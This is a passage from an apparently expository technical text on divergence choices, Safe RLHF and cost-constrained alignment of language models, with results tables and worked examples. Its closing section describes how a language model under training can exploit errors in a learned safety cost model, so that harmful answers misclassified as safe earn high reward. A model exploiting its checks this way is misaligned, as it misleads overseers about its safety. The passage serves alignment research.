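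They also ran 17 tests that required every text to have some feature, such as a particular word. One alternative method maximised the feature with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. When the feature was a very positive tone, two sentences made up 80% of the 10,000 texts this method produced. Both sentences had the feature, so counting successes alone would not have revealed the lack of variety.

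### Four divergences and one target

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) kept the target fixed and varied the divergence used in the second step. It compared forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation on 13 tasks, mostly with a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model. The pseudo-rewards are the same as in the earlier sections, with the target in place of the expert. For total variation, the pseudo-reward is ½ for a text the model writes too rarely and −½ for one it writes too often.

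In one group of tasks, the text had to contain a given word, such as "amazing". In another task, the target favoured positive sentiment. The table shows how often the required word appeared and each model's Self-BLEU score, which measures repetition as the overlap between different texts by the same model.

| Divergence | Texts with the required word | Repetition, word tasks | Repetition, sentiment task |
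|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 45% | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Total variation | 60% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Reverse KL | 60% | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The filtered model cannot be the target for reverse KL. A standard language model gives every text some probability, including texts the filter removes, so the divergence is always infinite. The 60% for reverse KL must therefore come from a softer target, which makes texts with the word more likely without removing the others.

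On the sentiment task, reverse KL produced the most positive texts but also the most repetitive ones. On the word tasks, the divergences hardly differed in repetition. Go and colleagues consider Jensen–Shannon a reasonable default because it balanced success and diversity best across the tasks. The differences between divergences persisted in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

Forward KL did worst on the word tasks even when they measured the result by forward KL, so a mismatch between the training objective and the metric cannot explain it. They suspect that noise is the cause. GPT-2 uses "amazing" in about one text in 1,000. At the start of training towards the filtered model, a text with the word therefore has a pseudo-reward of 1,000 under forward KL, and every other text has 0. A batch of 258 texts has a 77% chance of containing no text with the word, and when there is one, it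 dominates the update. Under Jensen–Shannon, the two pseudo-rewards differ by only about 6.9.

A further test used a target that the model could reproduce exactly. Reverse KL lost variety early in training but then recovered it, while forward KL still progressed more slowly. Reverse KL therefore seems to cause a lasting loss of variety only when the model is too limited to match the target, as with the driver and the tree. The slow progress of forward KL does not seem to depend on this limitation.

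In the three-route problem, the distance determined which permitted policy was best. But here the target already satisfies the constraint, so a model that could match the target would satisfy it too, whichever of the four divergences was used.

### Safe RLHF adds a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to earn a high predicted reward. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately. The first set of judgements trains a reward model R. The second trains a cost model C, whose score is meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. With π_ref for the reference model, the language model's task is to

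maximise E[R] − β D(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[C] ≤ −d

where β sets the strength of the KL penalty and d the strictness of the limit.

If every answer had the same reward, this would be the imitation problem with reverse KL. Where rewards differ, the model moves away from the reference whenever the gain in reward outweighs the KL penalty, even if the reference already meets the limit.

Dai and colleagues first require every answer to meet the limit, then limit the average cost instead because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter version. They intend d to control the probability of a harmful answer, but it does so only loosely. If 10% of answers have a cost of 5 and the rest have a cost of −5, the average is −4. Very harmless answers can offset harmful ones, which was impossible in the last section because costs were never negative.

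Training uses the primal-dual loop. One detail of the implementation affects how strict the limit can be. Dai and colleagues add half of the KL penalty to the cost instead of subtracting all of it from the reward, and they divide the combined objective by 1 + μ, where μ is the Lagrange multiplier. The model then maximises

E[R − μC] / (1+μ) − (β/2) D(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL penalty has the same weight for every μ, while the first term approaches −E[C] as μ grows, so the pressure to reduce cost levels off. If that pressure cannot bring the average cost down to the limit, raising μ further will not help.

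Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training and used the model from each round as the reference for the next. The KL penalty therefore limits how much the model changes within each round, but it does not keep the final model close to the original.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. People judged 53.08% of its answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds, and also judged the final model more helpful. This improvement can't all be attributed to the limit, because from the second round onwards the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. A more informative comparison, within the first round, tested the adjusted multiplier against seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, none of the fixed weights balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjusted multiplier.

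### Newer ways to enforce a cost limit

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly keeps this objective but solves it differently. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same loop to models that take images as well as text. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trains two models instead of the three that Safe RLHF needs. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from people's comparisons without a separate reward model, and it proves bounds on the loss of reward and the violation of the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

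*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. It also describes two replacements for the limit on average cost. One requires the model to be safe with high confidence, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs.

Guarantees that hold only for an average over many policies are of little use here, because storing hundreds of large language models is impractical. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) says that earlier work left open the question of a guarantee for the last model, and proposes an algorithm to provide one.

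### Forward and reverse KL when answers can be checked

Much recent training uses mathematics problems and others whose answers a program can check. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Models trained this way often become more accurate on a single attempt but give less varied answers, so they may solve fewer problems than the original model when both get many attempts.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains this with the filtered model from his earlier work with Khalifa. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best distribution multiplies the probability of each correct answer by exp(1/β) and then rescales. As β approaches zero, it approaches the filtered model, which keeps the full variety of correct answers. A developer can also choose β to meet a required share of correct answers, which is an expected constraint like the one on the biographies.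 If the reference is right half the time, a share of 95% needs a β of about 0.34.

The difficulty arises when the model cannot represent the best distribution. In Dymetman's example, the reference gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 to three correct answers and 0.25 to each of two wrong ones. Suppose training can reach only two models. One is right 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers as the reference does. The other is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The first is much closer to the filtered model, but the second scores better on the objective once β falls below about 0.064. Lowering β to get more correct answers can therefore remove most of the variety in the model's answers.

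*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to reverse KL, and proposes matching a target distribution instead. In experiments for *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), reverse KL led to a single style of solution and forward KL to several. Reverse KL did even worse on problems unlike those in training. The paper proposes that forward KL helps because it keeps training the model on what it could already do.

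*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that forward KL did much better when the reference was a rough modification of the current model. Forward KL suits such a reference better because the reference is useful for identifying tokens worth keeping but is not worth copying closely.

Not all the evidence favours forward KL, as the earlier result from *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows. Staying close to the reference model can also be a mistake in itself. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a KL penalty preserves variety but lowers training accuracy, and that it can hinder learning if the original model is weak.

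These comparisons concern correctness and variety and do not include a separate cost limit. The work on cost limits generally keeps reverse KL. Neither group of experiments shows which direction of KL is better for a language model that has to meet a cost limit.

### The reference model is not a safe expert

A driver who never leaves the road provides evidence about what is safe, but a reference model may not. Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers to more than half of the test prompts, so keeping a new model close to it preserves its fluency and knowledge but does not make the new model safe.

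On the path with the forbidden state, reverse KL prevented the learner from doing anything the expert never did. It also loses that guarantee here, because the reference model gives every text some probability, so the penalty for an unusual answer is finite. If the reference gives an answer a probability of one in a million, a model that always gives that answer has a reverse KL of only 13.8. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.38, so an extra reward of 1.4 outweighs it.

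Safety therefore depends on the cost, which in Safe RLHF comes from a learned model. In the third round, this model correctly classified 85.88% of answers as safe or unsafe. If half of the reference model's answers were harmful and the cost model misclassified 14% of each group, removing every answer with a positive cost would still leave 14% of the remaining answers harmful. The measured cost would nevertheless meet the limit. Training can make this worse, because a harmful answer misclassified as safe may also earn a high reward.

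Dai and colleagues' final figure of 2.45%, which comes from human judgements, is much better than this. They collected new judgements and retrained the cost model in each round, so they could correct errors that the language model had begun to exploit. But human judgements are also uncertain, since the crowdworkers' agreement rate on safety was only 66.53% in the first round.
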